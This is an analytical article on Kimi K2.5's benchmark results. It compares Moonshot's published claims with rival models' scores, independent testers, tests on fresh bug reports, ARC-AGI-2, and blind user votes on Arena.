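| Computer use | OSWorld-Verified: desktop tasks with mouse and keyboard | 63.3 | 8.6* | 66.3 | 20.7* |

Moonshot's full table has 51 rows. Two contain only swarm scores, and the other 49 have a score for at least one of the three rivals. K2.5 beats every rival with a score in 14 of them, some in 28 and none in 7:

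| Ability | Rows | Beats every rival | Beats some | Beats none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and knowledge | 10 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Coding | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Search and office work | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Images | 15 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Video | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Computer use | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Some rows lack a score for one or two rivals, which makes it easier for K2.5 to beat all those that have one. In the 39 rows with scores for all three rivals, K2.5 beats all of them in 11, one or two in 24 and none in 4.

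Many of the 14 leads are very small. K2.5 beats its closest rival by less than half a point on four tests: MathVista, BLINK, OmniDocBench and MotionBench. It leads by more than 4 points only on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Seal-0, InfoVQA and BrowseComp with context management.

### Research with tools

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Without tools, K2.5 scored lowest of the four models, but with tools it scored highest. Tools added 20.1 points to its score, compared with 12.4 for Opus 4.5, 11.0 for GPT-5.2 and 8.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. K2.5's gain was almost as large on questions with pictures (from 21.3 to 39.8) as on text-only questions (from 31.5 to 51.8).

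K2.5 may be better than its rivals at using tools, but the models did not all have the same ones. The rivals' scores on this exam are published results that their developers obtained with their own search systems and prompts. Moonshot gave K2.5 a search engine, a browser and a Python interpreter. In the system prompt, Moonshot called the problem "Very Difficult" and told the model it must use tools. When the context became too long, the harness kept K2.5's reasoning but deleted all except the latest tool results. Moonshot also blocked access to Hugging Face to keep the model from finding any leaked answers there.

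GPT-5.2 Pro, a stronger version of GPT-5.2, almost matched K2.5 on this test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) gives it a score of 50.0 with tools, which is 0.2 points (about five questions) below K2.5. Moonshot compared its swarm with GPT-5.2 Pro on BrowseComp but left that model out of the main table. K2.5's 4.4-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro is about 110 questions, too many to be due to chance.

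On Seal-0, K2.5 leads Opus 4.5 by 9.7 points. The test has only 111 questions, so the lead is about 11 questions, though Moonshot averaged the scores over four runs. K2.5's leads on the other search tests are smaller, at 1.0 point on DeepSearchQA and 1.6 points on FinSearchComp, a test of financial research. Moonshot ran both tests only once, so the two models were practically level on them.

The rule that a task fails when the model runs out of context may also have hurt Opus 4.5 on these search tests, because its context window was 200,000 tokens, compared with K2.5's 256,000.

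### Software engineering

K2.5 does not beat all its rivals on any coding test. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a real problem reported in a Python project. A model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. K2.5 solved about 20 fewer tasks than Opus 4.5 and 16 fewer than GPT-5.2, but three more than Gemini 3 Pro.

K2.5 did slightly better on the multilingual version of the test, where its score of 73.0 was second to Opus 4.5's 77.5. On SWE-Bench Pro, it scored 50.7, about 5 points below both GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. OpenAI says that SWE-Bench Pro covers four programming languages and is meant to be harder and less likely to overlap with training data.

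CyberGym tests whether a model can find and reproduce a known weakness in open-source software from a short description, a skill useful to both defenders and attackers. K2.5 trails Opus 4.5 by 9.3 points, or about 140 of the 1,507 tasks that Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. K2.5 also trails Opus 4.5 by 9.4 points on PaperBench, where a model has to write the code behind published AI research. In competitive programming, K2.5 beats Opus 4.5 by 2.8 points on both LiveCodeBench and OJBench but loses to Gemini 3 Pro.

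For the SWE-bench tests, Moonshot AI built its own harness with six simple tools, including a command line, a file viewer and a text-replacement tool, and wrote system prompts for these tasks. The comparison is therefore partly between harnesses. K2.5 scored best with thinking turned off, and those are the scores in the table. Trying two modes and reporting the better one gives a developer a small advantage.

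Moonshot ran Terminal-Bench with the test's standard harness, Terminus-2. It again turned off K2.5's thinking, because its way of handling the model's long reasoning did not work with that harness. K2.5 might have scored higher with thinking on, but GPT-5.2's 54.0 may also be too low. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives GPT-5.2 a score of 62.2, which would widen its lead over K2.5 from 3.2 points to 11.4. The two GPT-5.2 scores may come from different harnesses.

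### Memory and mathematics

Gemini 3 Pro answered almost twice as many questions correctly as K2.5 on SimpleQA Verified, which tests how many facts a model can recall without looking them up. K2.5's weak recall is consistent with its results on Humanity's Last Exam, where it gained the most from search. The SimpleQA score matters less to someone who uses the model with web search. Without search, K2.5 is more likely than Gemini 3 Pro to get a name or date wrong, or to have no answer.

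The AIME 2025 scores are too close to the maximum to separate the models well. K2.5 missed just over one of the 30 questions on average. Anthropic suspects that training data containing the questions or answers may have inflated Opus 4.6's AIME score, and the same could be true of other models. On IMO-AnswerBench, a harder set of olympiad problems, K2.5 scored 81.8, behind GPT-5.2 at 86.3 and Gemini 3 Pro at 83.1, and ahead of Opus 4.5 at 78.5.

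### Rivals' scores that Moonshot measured

Moonshot itself measured about half of the rivals' scores in the table. The company says it tested those rivals under the same conditions as K2.5, which makes the scores easier to compare, but a setting that suits K2.5 can lower a rival's score. Twelve of K2.5's 14 leads involve at least one rival's score that Moonshot measured, all except Humanity's Last Exam with tools and BrowseComp with context management. In seven of those twelve, Moonshot measured every rival's score.

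Some of Moonshot's measurements agree with outside figures. Its MMMU-Pro score for GPT-5.2 is 79.5, the same as OpenAI's reported score without tools. On CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, Moonshot gives Opus 4.5 67.2 per cent. *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, from the newsletter thezvi, gives it 68.7 without an image-cropping tool and 77 with one. K2.5 scored 77.5, which is about 10 points above Moonshot's figure for Opus 4.5 but about level with the newsletter's figure for Opus 4.5 with the tool. GPT-5.2's score on the same test also rises with tools, from 82.1 to 88.7 when it can use Python.

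The computer-use scores are much harder to trust. Moonshot measured 8.6 per cent for GPT-5.2 on OSWorld-Verified, but OpenAI reports 47.3. In all its computer-use tests, Moonshot used the same prompt, which instructed every model to describe its next step and then write Python code to move the mouse or press keys. A model trained to control a computer through a different interface could fail because of this format. Moonshot does not explain the low scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. K2.5 scored 63.3, which is still 16 points above OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.2 and close to Opus 4.5's 66.3.

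Gemini 3 Pro's score on InfoVQA, a set of questions about infographics, also looks wrong. Moonshot measured 57.2 per cent, compared with 92.6 for K2.5. But Gemini scored 90.3 on OCRBench and 88.5 on OmniDocBench, which tests how accurately a model transcribes documents. A model that reads text and documents so well should not score so low on infographics, so a fault in the test run or the scoring is a likely explanation.

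### GPT-5.2's failed and missing runs

In about 10 per cent of Moonshot's vision runs, GPT-5.2 returned no answer even after three retries. Moonshot counted these runs as wrong and acknowledged that the resulting scores may be too low. If the failures had nothing to do with the difficulty of the question, dividing by 0.9 gives an estimate of what GPT-5.2 would have scored without them. For LongVideoBench, that is

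76.5 / 0.9 = 85.0,

which is higher than K2.5's 79.8. The same correction would put GPT-5.2 ahead on three other tests where K2.5 beats every rival: MathVista (92.0 against 90.1), InfoVQA (93.3 against 92.6) and MotionBench (72.0 against 70.4). K2.5 would keep its lead on OCRBench, where GPT-5.2 would rise only to 89.7, and on SimpleVQA, a test of facts about pictures.

The correction is too large if GPT-5.2 mostly failed on hard questions that it would have got wrong anyway. The failures may also have been uneven across tests, since Moonshot's MMMU-Pro score for GPT-5.2 matches OpenAI's. At least one score changed within days. Moonshot's launch table gave GPT-5.2 a score of 82.1 on Video-MME, a video test, and the technical report gives 86.0. Moonshot does not explain the change, which cut K2.5's lead from 5.3 points to 1.4.

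GPT-5.2 has no score in eight of the 49 rows. Moonshot said it could not get stable access to the model and skipped some of the more expensive tests. K2.5 beats both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in three of those eight rows (FinSearchComp, BLINK and LVBench), but GPT-5.2 might have scored higher in some of them.

Moonshot also used a lower reasoning setting for GPT-5.2 on LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test on long documents. At the highest setting, GPT-5.2 often wrote out an answer instead of choosing an option. GPT-5.2 scored 54.5 and K2.5 scored 61.0. On AA-LCR, another long-document test, GPT-5.2 led K2.5 by 72.3 to 70.0. Moonshot included AA-LCR in the launch table but left it out of the technical report.

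### Where Moonshot's text and table disagree

ZeroBench consists of 100 visual puzzles chosen to be almost impossible for current models. Moonshot AI writes that K2.5, with 9 per cent alone and 11 per cent with tools, is "substantially ahead of competing models". Its table shows something else:

| | K2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 9 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
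| With tools | 11 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

Without tools, K2.5 ties with GPT-5.2 on this test. It comes second to Gemini 3 Pro when tools are allowed. Each point represents one puzzle, so the test can hardly separate the top models.

In the text, Moonshot also calls K2.5's computer use "state-of-the-art", although Opus 4.5 scores higher in both computer-use rows. In the second row, WebArena, which tests tasks on websites, Opus 4.5 leads by 63.4 to 58.9. Moonshot measured Opus 4.5's score without the browser tools that Anthropic had used, so its lead might have been larger with them.

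A smaller inconsistency is that Moonshot AI averaged K2.5's mathematics competition scores over 32 runs according to the launch post, but over 64 according to the technical report. This makes little difference to the results, but it means that the published settings are not always reliable enough to repeat a test exactly.

Moonshot's published results include benchmarks on which K2.5 trailed Gemini 3 Pro. On WorldVQA, which Moonshot created, K2.5 came second, 1.1 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. On BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills, K2.5 scored 36.5 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7.

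### Tokens per answer

Across the seven tests mentioned earlier in connection with Toggle, K2.5 averaged about 24,000 tokens per answer, compared with about 29,000 for K2 Thinking, 18,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 14,000 for Gemini 3 Pro. Moonshot gives no figures for other rivals.

Gemini 3 Pro also scored higher on six of the seven tests, despite K2.5's longer reasoning. The scores in the main table don't reflect this extra work, which affects waiting time and cost. Moonshot gives no token counts for GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.5.

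### Internal office tests

Moonshot built two tests of office work. The AI Office Benchmark assesses finished documents, spreadsheets and slides, and the General Agent Benchmark compares performance on longer tasks with that of human experts. According to the launch post, K2.5 did 59.3 per cent better than K2 Thinking on the first and 24.3 per cent better on the second.

The description attached to the post's chart gives different improvements, 71.2 and 39.0 per cent. These may be K2.5's scores, mislabelled as improvements. K2 Thinking would then have scored about 45 on the first test (71.2 / 1.593) and 31 on the second (39.0 / 1.243). Moonshot AI does not publish the tasks or say how many there are, so nobody outside the company can check this.

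Neither result shows how K2.5 compares with GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. K2 Thinking could not process images, which would have made it harder to check the layout of a slide or a page. K2.5 was therefore likely to do somewhat better than K2 Thinking even if it was no better at planning the work.

### Whether K2.5 was ahead overall

Taken one rival at a time, K2.5 wins more than half of the rows against each of them:

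| Rival | Rows K2.5 wins | Image and video rows | All other rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22 of 41 | 14 of 19 | 8 of 22 |
| Opus 4.5 | 34 of 49 | 21 of 21 | 13 of 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25 of 46 | 11 of 21 | 14 of 25 |

These totals depend heavily on Moonshot's choice of tests. Moonshot included 21 rows on images and video but only nine on coding. Outside images and video, K2.5 loses to GPT-5.2 in most rows and beats Opus 4.5 in slightly fewer than half. The failed runs distort K2.5's image and video results against GPT-5.2. Someone choosing a model for programming would learn more from the coding rows than from any total.

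The table supports the claim that K2.5 was ahead of all three rivals at answering hard questions with tools and at researching questions on which web pages conflict. K2.5 was probably also ahead at reading text in images. Its leads on long videos are less certain because some of GPT-5.2's runs failed or were missing. In most other areas, at least one of the three rivals was better, so the table does not support the claim that K2.5 was ahead of them in general.

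Press reports at the time mostly described the results in this narrower way. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model* put K2.5 ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on agent tasks but behind GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 on software engineering. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* credited it with beating the three American models on "some vision and agentic benchmarks". K2.5 had a much clearer lead over the two open-weight models in the table, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-VL, beating them in every row where they had scores.

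K2.5 soon lost even its narrower lead over the American models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 nine days after K2.5. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the model led all other frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam and did better than any other model on BrowseComp. In March, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 52.1 on the exam with tools, 1.9 points above K2.5.

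## Benchmark tests by outside organisations

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, published its results for K2.5 on the day of the release. K2.5 ranked first among open-weight models and, overall, behind only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Other testers also ranked it highly in early 2026. But their scores were lower than Moonshot's on the same tests, and K2.5 did less well on newly collected programming tasks.

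### The Intelligence Index

K2.5 in thinking mode scored 47 on version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to the company's *Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The table compares this score with those of the leading models of the time and includes scores on two of the tests that make up the index. The rivals' scores come from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a DeepLearning.AI article published shortly before K2.5's release.

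| Model | Intelligence Index | GDPval-AA (office work) | AA-Omniscience (recalling facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 1428 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 | 1399 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | below K2.5 | 13 |
| K2.5 | 47 | 1309 | −11 |
| GLM-4.7 (open-weight) | 42 | 1185 | – |

The index is a weighted average of ten tests. Besides the two in the table, it includes Humanity's Last Exam and tests of customer support, command-line work, scientific programming, long documents, following instructions, graduate-level science and unpublished physics problems. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same prompts, and the only tools are a command line and web access. All the questions are text, so K2.5's skill with images, one of its strengths in Moonshot's own table, doesn't count towards its score of 47.

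Because the index is an average, models with similar scores can differ widely on individual tasks. K2.5 is only one point behind Gemini 3 Pro, but it is clearly better at office work and much worse at recalling facts.

Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable, because the tests change. For version 4.0, Artificial Analysis dropped three tests that the best models had almost mastered, including the AIME 2025 maths competition, on which GPT-5.2 scored 96.9 per cent. One of the replacements was the physics problem set CritPt, on which GPT-5.2 had the top score of 11.6 per cent. If all ten tests had equal weight, replacing AIME 2025 with CritPt would lower GPT-5.2's average by 8.5 points.

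In November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, a score of 36. Artificial Analysis has presumably made its index harder again, so this score doesn't show that K2.5 is the better model. Haiku 5.5 solves about five times as many of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles described below as K2.5 does.

Artificial Analysis spent 371 dollars running its index on K2.5. It spent more than four times as much on each of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but less than a fifth as much on DeepSeek V3.2. K2.5 generated 89 million tokens, which accounted for 267 of the 371 dollars at Moonshot's price of 3 dollars per million. About 82 million were reasoning tokens, compared with about 95 million for K2 Thinking and about 160 million for GLM-4.7, so K2.5 used fairly few tokens for an open-weight model of its standard. Artificial Analysis still describes it as "very verbose" on its model page, because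 the comparison group there includes models that don't reason.

### Office work

GDPval-AA asks models to produce documents such as presentations, spreadsheets and diagrams. The models work in Stirrup, Artificial Analysis's own harness, with a command line and a web browser. Two models get the same task, and Gemini 3 Pro judges which result is better or calls a tie. The company turns these verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will win:

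P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rival's rating − own rating) / 400))

By this formula, K2.5's rating of 1309 implies that it would produce the better document in about 34 per cent of comparisons with GPT-5.2 and 37 per cent of those with Opus 4.5, counting a tie as half a win. Artificial Analysis puts K2.5's win rate against GLM-4.7, the previous open-weight leader, at 66 per cent.

Using a model as the judge is a weakness, because Gemini 3 Pro might miss a wrong spreadsheet formula that an accountant would notice, or give higher ratings to a certain style of slide. It doesn't seem to have strongly favoured its own work, since it rated K2.5 above itself.

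### How often K2.5 makes up an answer

AA-Omniscience is a set of factual questions in many technical fields, which the model may decline to answer. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining scores zero. The total runs from −100 to 100. K2.5 scored −11, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Few models scored above zero at the time.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which was 64 per cent for K2.5 and 74 per cent for K2 Thinking. This doesn't mean that 64 per cent of K2.5's answers were wrong. The rate leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly:

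hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* defines the hallucination rate differently, as wrong answers divided by all answers, but its own figures contradict that definition. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88 per cent but was right on 54 per cent of the questions, so it cannot have been wrong on 88 per cent of its answers. With the formula above, Gemini was wrong on 88 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, or about 40 per cent of all the questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to its published score of 13.

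The same arithmetic gives an estimate of what K2.5 did with every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 40 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 33 | 24 |
| K2.5 | 32 | 43 | 24 |

Artificial Analysis calls K2.5's hallucination rate "comparatively low", and it is well below Gemini's. But K2.5 gave at least as many wrong answers as Gemini, because it knew fewer of the right ones. A low hallucination rate means that a model often admits it doesn't know. It is a poor guide to how many false statements a user will meet, which also depends on how much the model knows. K2.5 declined to answer about as often as Opus 4.5 but gave ten more wrong answers per 100 questions.

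### Law, finance and other professional work

Vals AI (2026), a company that tests models on professional tasks, also ranked K2.5 first among open-weight models on its general index and on one that includes images. K2.5 beat every other open-weight model on 13 of the 17 tests that Vals ran. On CorpFin, a finance test, it also beat the closed models by about 2 points, though it took much longer to answer than most of the other top models. It came third on SAGE, a test that uses images. Its worst result was 16th place on CaseLaw, a legal test.

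Vals ran K2.5 on Moonshot's own API with the settings the company recommended, so a badly configured host can't have lowered the scores. K2.5 was the cheapest model in the top ten of both indices. The results support part of what Moonshot claimed at launch. They are more convincing than the company's own table because Vals chose the tests and compared K2.5 with more open-weight models.

Vals's scores also change from one version of a test to the next. In April, K2.5 scored 59.6 per cent on Vals's index. Vals's page for the model later showed an accuracy of 50.5 per cent, slightly below the 50.97 per cent shown for its predecessor, K2 Thinking. Vals had probably revised the index between the two measurements, so the lower figure does not mean that K2.5 had become worse than K2 Thinking.

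### Where outside scores differ from Moonshot's

Four of Moonshot's results have a direct outside counterpart:

| Test | Moonshot | Outside tester | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 78.5 | 75 | Artificial Analysis |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 76.8 | 71.4 | SWE-bench team |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 87.6 | 78.9 | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 30.1 | 12.3 | Artificial Analysis |

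The last two differences probably arise mostly because K2.5 was tested in different modes. The outside scores come from Design for Online's *MoonshotAI*, which republishes figures from Artificial Analysis and lists K2.5 with an index score of 37.3 instead of 47. The page doesn't name the mode, but the scores fit K2.5 with thinking turned off, while Moonshot's are for thinking mode. If so, thinking raised K2.5's index score by about 10 points, and K2.5 in instant mode was weaker than GLM-4.7.

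Moonshot's and Artificial Analysis's MMMU-Pro scores for K2.5 differ by only 3.5 points, but that is enough to change the ranking. Moonshot had K2.5 beating Opus 4.5 by 4.5 points, while Artificial Analysis found K2.5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 roughly level, slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis tested K2.5 with its reasoning on, so the mode doesn't explain the gap. Differences in prompt wording or in how each tester extracted the final answer may be responsible.

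K2.5 scored 5.4 points lower on SWE-bench Verified when the benchmark's own team tested it in February 2026 than it had in Moonshot's test, a difference of 27 of the 500 tasks. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the team's top ten models. The most likely cause of the gap is the harness. The team's comparison, which the SWE-bench website calls "Bash Only", gives every model the same simple environment and system prompt, while Moonshot used its own tools and prompts. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also scored lower than in Moonshot's table, by 4.1 and 7.2 points respectively. All three models seem to have benefited from harnesses their developers chose, and K2.5's benefit was not unusually large.

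Moonshot also ran its test with thinking off, while the SWE-bench team used a high level of reasoning. K2.5 came eighth in the team's ranking, 1.4 points behind GPT-5.2 and 0.6 points ahead of DeepSeek V3.2. The standard error on 500 tasks is about 2 points, so the order of these three could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.5's lead of 5.4 points over K2.5 is more likely to be real.

Testers don't always run the same tasks either. The research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. If K2.5 had failed all 16 in the SWE-bench team's run, leaving them out would raise its score from 71.4 to 73.8. That would remove nearly half of the difference from Moonshot's score.

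### Bugs too recent to have been in the training data

The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from well-known public projects, and the correct fixes have been online for years, so a model may have seen some of them in training. Even if it has not, a developer who checks every new version against the same 500 tasks may end up with a model that suits those tasks better than ordinary programming. Both problems are forms of overfitting, which a test with new questions can help detect.

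SWE-rebench (2026) collects bug reports and fixes from GitHub each month and runs all models on them in its own harness. The January round had only 48 tasks, according to AI-Radar (2026), and the February round had 57. The table compares scores from these rounds with the SWE-bench team's scores on the older, public tasks. January scores for several models come from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* (2026).

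| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks, January | New tasks, February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8 | 43.8 | – |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8 | 39.6 | 54.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6 | 52.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8 | 51.7 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5 | 72.8 | 42.1 | 62.8 |
| K2.5 | 71.4 | 37.9 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.8 | – | 60.9 |
| K2 Thinking | – | 43.8 | 57.4 |

All the models do worse on the new tasks. This alone doesn't prove overfitting, because the new tasks may be harder, but a much larger drop than rivals' would suggest it. K2.5's score falls by 12.9 points between the public tasks and the February round, compared with 8.4 for GPT-5.2 and about 10 for Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The difference of about 3 points from the last three models is equivalent to fewer than two tasks out of 57, so it is no evidence that K2.5 was unusually overfitted. MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight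 model, falls by 21.2 points and is a more plausible case of overfitting.

The February round is the better test of K2.5. Moonshot published the final weights on 27 January, so the training data can't include bug reports from February. Many of the January tasks predate the release, though they were probably still too recent for Moonshot to have trained on them.

K2.5's score on SWE-rebench rose from 37.9 to 58.5 per cent between the two rounds, although its weights were the same. The tasks were new, and SWE-rebench had also changed its method. It removed a limit of 80 steps per task and began to give models the names and descriptions of functions that the hidden tests would call. For some tasks, a correct fix had previously failed only because the model chose a different function name.

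Oddly, K2 Thinking beat its successor, K2.5, by 5.9 points on SWE-rebench in January, a gap of about three tasks out of 48. SWE-rebench gives K2.5's score an error of only 1.2 points, but this seems to reflect repeated runs on the same tasks. A different set of 48 tasks could easily move the score by 7 points. SWE-rebench also described the result as a split between the "thinking" and "base" variants, which suggests that it ran K2.5 with thinking off. In February, K2.5 led by 1.1 points, used less than half as many tokens and cost about a third as much per task.

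K2.5's best feature in this test was its low price. It came 16th in the February ranking at 21 cents a task, and only one of the 15 entries above it was cheaper: Step-3.5-Flash, another Chinese model. Opus 4.6 cost $1.12 a task and solved about four more of the 57 tasks than K2.5 did.

### ARC-AGI-2

K2.5 did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. K2.5 solved 11.8 per cent, at 28 cents a puzzle.

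People need no special knowledge for these puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the foundation gave each one to between two and ten members of the public, and at least two of them solved it. The foundation bases its main rankings on unpublished puzzles, so that a model can't do well by having seen the answers. It treats cost as part of the result, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that a model should solve problems with few resources. When a model doesn't finish a test, the foundation marks the remaining tasks as wrong.

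K2.5 correctly answered 87.6 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions, by Moonshot's count, but solved only about one in eight puzzles that ordinary people can solve. Its high scores on familiar kinds of question are thus a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar ones. The gap doesn't show that K2.5 had memorised the science questions, because the two tests need different abilities and much of what a model learns from scientific text is of no use in a grid puzzle. The SWE-rebench results are more encouraging because they involved new tasks, though of a familiar kind.

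### K2.5 by later measures

Other open-weight models caught up with K2.5 within weeks. MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5 scored higher in the SWE-bench team's February run. By April, seven open-weight models ranked above K2.5 on SWE-rebench's February tasks, although some led by less than a point. One of the seven, Qwen3.5-27B, has 27 billion parameters in total, fewer than K2.5 uses for a single token.

Moonshot's K2.6 scored 54 on the Intelligence Index in April, 7 points more than K2.5 and 3 fewer than the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Artificial Analysis gave it a rating of 1520 for office work, which implies it would beat K2.5 in about 77 per cent of comparisons. K2.6 used about 160 million reasoning tokens on the index, roughly twice as many as K2.5, so part of the improvement came from more computation per answer.

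K2.6's hallucination rate was 39 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for K2.5 in the same report, and its AA-Omniscience score rose from −11 to 6. By the same arithmetic as before, K2.6 answered about 32 of every 100 questions correctly, the same as K2.5, but it gave about 26 wrong answers instead of 43 and declined 41 questions instead of 24. In three months, Moonshot had made the model much better at declining questions it couldn't answer correctly, without noticeably increasing its factual knowledge.

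K2.6 scored 63.9 per cent on Vals AI's index in April, compared with 63.2 for GLM 5.1 and 59.6 for K2.5. Vals also measured K2.6 at 74.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, lower than the score Moonshot had reported for the weaker K2.5, which is another sign of how much these scores depend on the test setup. GLM 5.2 became the leading open-weight model on the index in June, according to Vals AI's *GLM 5.2 is the new open-weight SOTA on the Vals Index* (2026).

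Scores have since risen most on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* (2026) lists Moonshot's K3 at 60.4 per cent in July, five times K2.5's score, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent in November.

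## Coding from images, Kimi Code and users' reports

Moonshot promoted K2.5 with benchmark scores and examples of its work, many of them web pages. The company calls one of the model's main strengths "coding with vision". A user can show K2.5 what to build instead of describing it, and the model can check the result by looking at it.

### Building a page from a picture or a recording

Moonshot trained K2.5 on screenshots paired with code, including HTML, React (a library for interactive pages) and SVG (a format for drawings written as code). A screenshot of a web page shows the model the layout, colours and wording. Given a screenshot of a shop's front page, the model can copy the columns and prices, but it has to guess what happens when someone clicks "Buy" and can't recover the database behind the page.

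A screen recording shows some of a website's behaviour, such as a menu sliding open or pictures fading in as the user scrolls. Moonshot AI demonstrated this by having K2.5 rebuild a website from a video. The model can still miss quick effects. In its tests on short videos, Moonshot gave the model 128 evenly spaced frames, or about one every half-second for a one-minute recording, so a button that flashes for a fifth of a second could fall between two frames. Moonshot doesn't say how many frames it used for the website.

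The company reports state-of-the-art results in turning images and video into code, but these come from internal evaluations whose scores it has not published. None of the nine coding tests in its main benchmark table involves reproducing a design from a picture.

### Visual debugging

In visual debugging, the model looks for faults in a picture of the web page it has made. Programmers usually find faults through error messages and tests, but a page can pass every test and still look wrong, for example if a white heading sits on a white background.

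Moonshot's main example is a page that applies the style of *La Danse*, Henri Matisse's painting of dancers in a ring, to the Kimi app. The work went roughly like this:

1. K2.5 took in the visual material and looked up documentation.
2. It wrote the code for the page.
3. It looked at the page that the code produced. For this step, the harness has to display the page and send the model a screenshot.
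4. It changed the code and looked again, repeating the last two steps without human help.

Suppose one of the dancers covers the box where the user types. The code gives each element's position as numbers, all of them valid, so the program reports no error. The overlap is obvious in a screenshot. The model can move the dancer and take another screenshot to check that the overlap is gone and that the move hasn't caused a new problem.

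A screenshot of 1,400 by 840 pixels takes up 1,500 tokens, so twenty rounds of visual checking would use 30,000 tokens, or only about 11 per cent of K2.5's context window. But K2.5 scored low on BabyVision, the test of basic visual skills, so it may well fail to detect and correct a small misalignment that a designer would spot.

Moonshot AI calls the Matisse page a "breakthrough in autonomous visual debugging". The page shows that K2.5 can complete the loop, but not how often, because Moonshot chose the example and doesn't say how many others it tried. If a model succeeds on one such task in ten, a company that tries twenty tasks still has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success to publish.

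### Kimi Code

Moonshot made the Matisse page with Kimi Code, its coding agent. Kimi Code runs in a terminal, the text window where developers type commands. The developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the model reads and edits files, runs commands and uses their output to decide what to do next. It also connects to editors such as VSCode, Cursor and Zed. Developers can show it a screenshot or recording of a broken page instead of explaining what is wrong.

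Kimi Code also finds and imports the skills and tool connections a developer has already set up. A skill is a set of written instructions for a recurring job, such as a company's procedure for releasing a new version of its app. The connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside software such as a database. Importing these makes it easier to switch from a rival agent, since the developer doesn't have to set everything up again.

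Kimi Code is fully open source, unlike K2.5 itself. VibecodedThis reports in *Kimi Code and K2.5* that the program has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone change the code and use it commercially. Users can press Ctrl-X to run commands directly without leaving the agent.

Moonshot measures this kind of work with an internal test called Kimi Code Bench. Its tasks cover several programming languages and include building programs, debugging, writing tests, scripting and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Moonshot reports "consistent and meaningful improvements over K2" on every type of task. K2 is a text-only model without long reasoning, so it is easy to beat, and comparing K2.5 with it reveals little about coding with vision. The tasks are private, and Moonshot doesn't mention any rival in its description of the results.

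### Blind votes

Users' votes are a better guide to how K2.5 compared with other models. The best-known votes come from Arena (2026), formerly LMArena, a website where people enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. On its web-development board, they choose between two working websites. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, Arena also shows users faulty pages, so a model that often produces them should lose votes.

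Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry statistical model, which finds the ratings that best fit all the results at once. As with the Elo ratings for office work described above, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of their contests.

The table shows K2.5 in thinking mode. The vision ratings are from Arena on 6 February 2026 and the web-development ratings from 9 February. The text ratings come from CodeSOTA's *Best Open-Weight Models* (2026), a March compilation of Arena's data. The last column applies the Elo formula to the gap between K2.5 and the leader.

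| Board | K2.5's place | K2.5's rating | Leader's rating | K2.5's expected share of wins against the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 6th | 1251 | 1289 | 45% |
| Web development | 7th | 1446 | 1576 | 32% |
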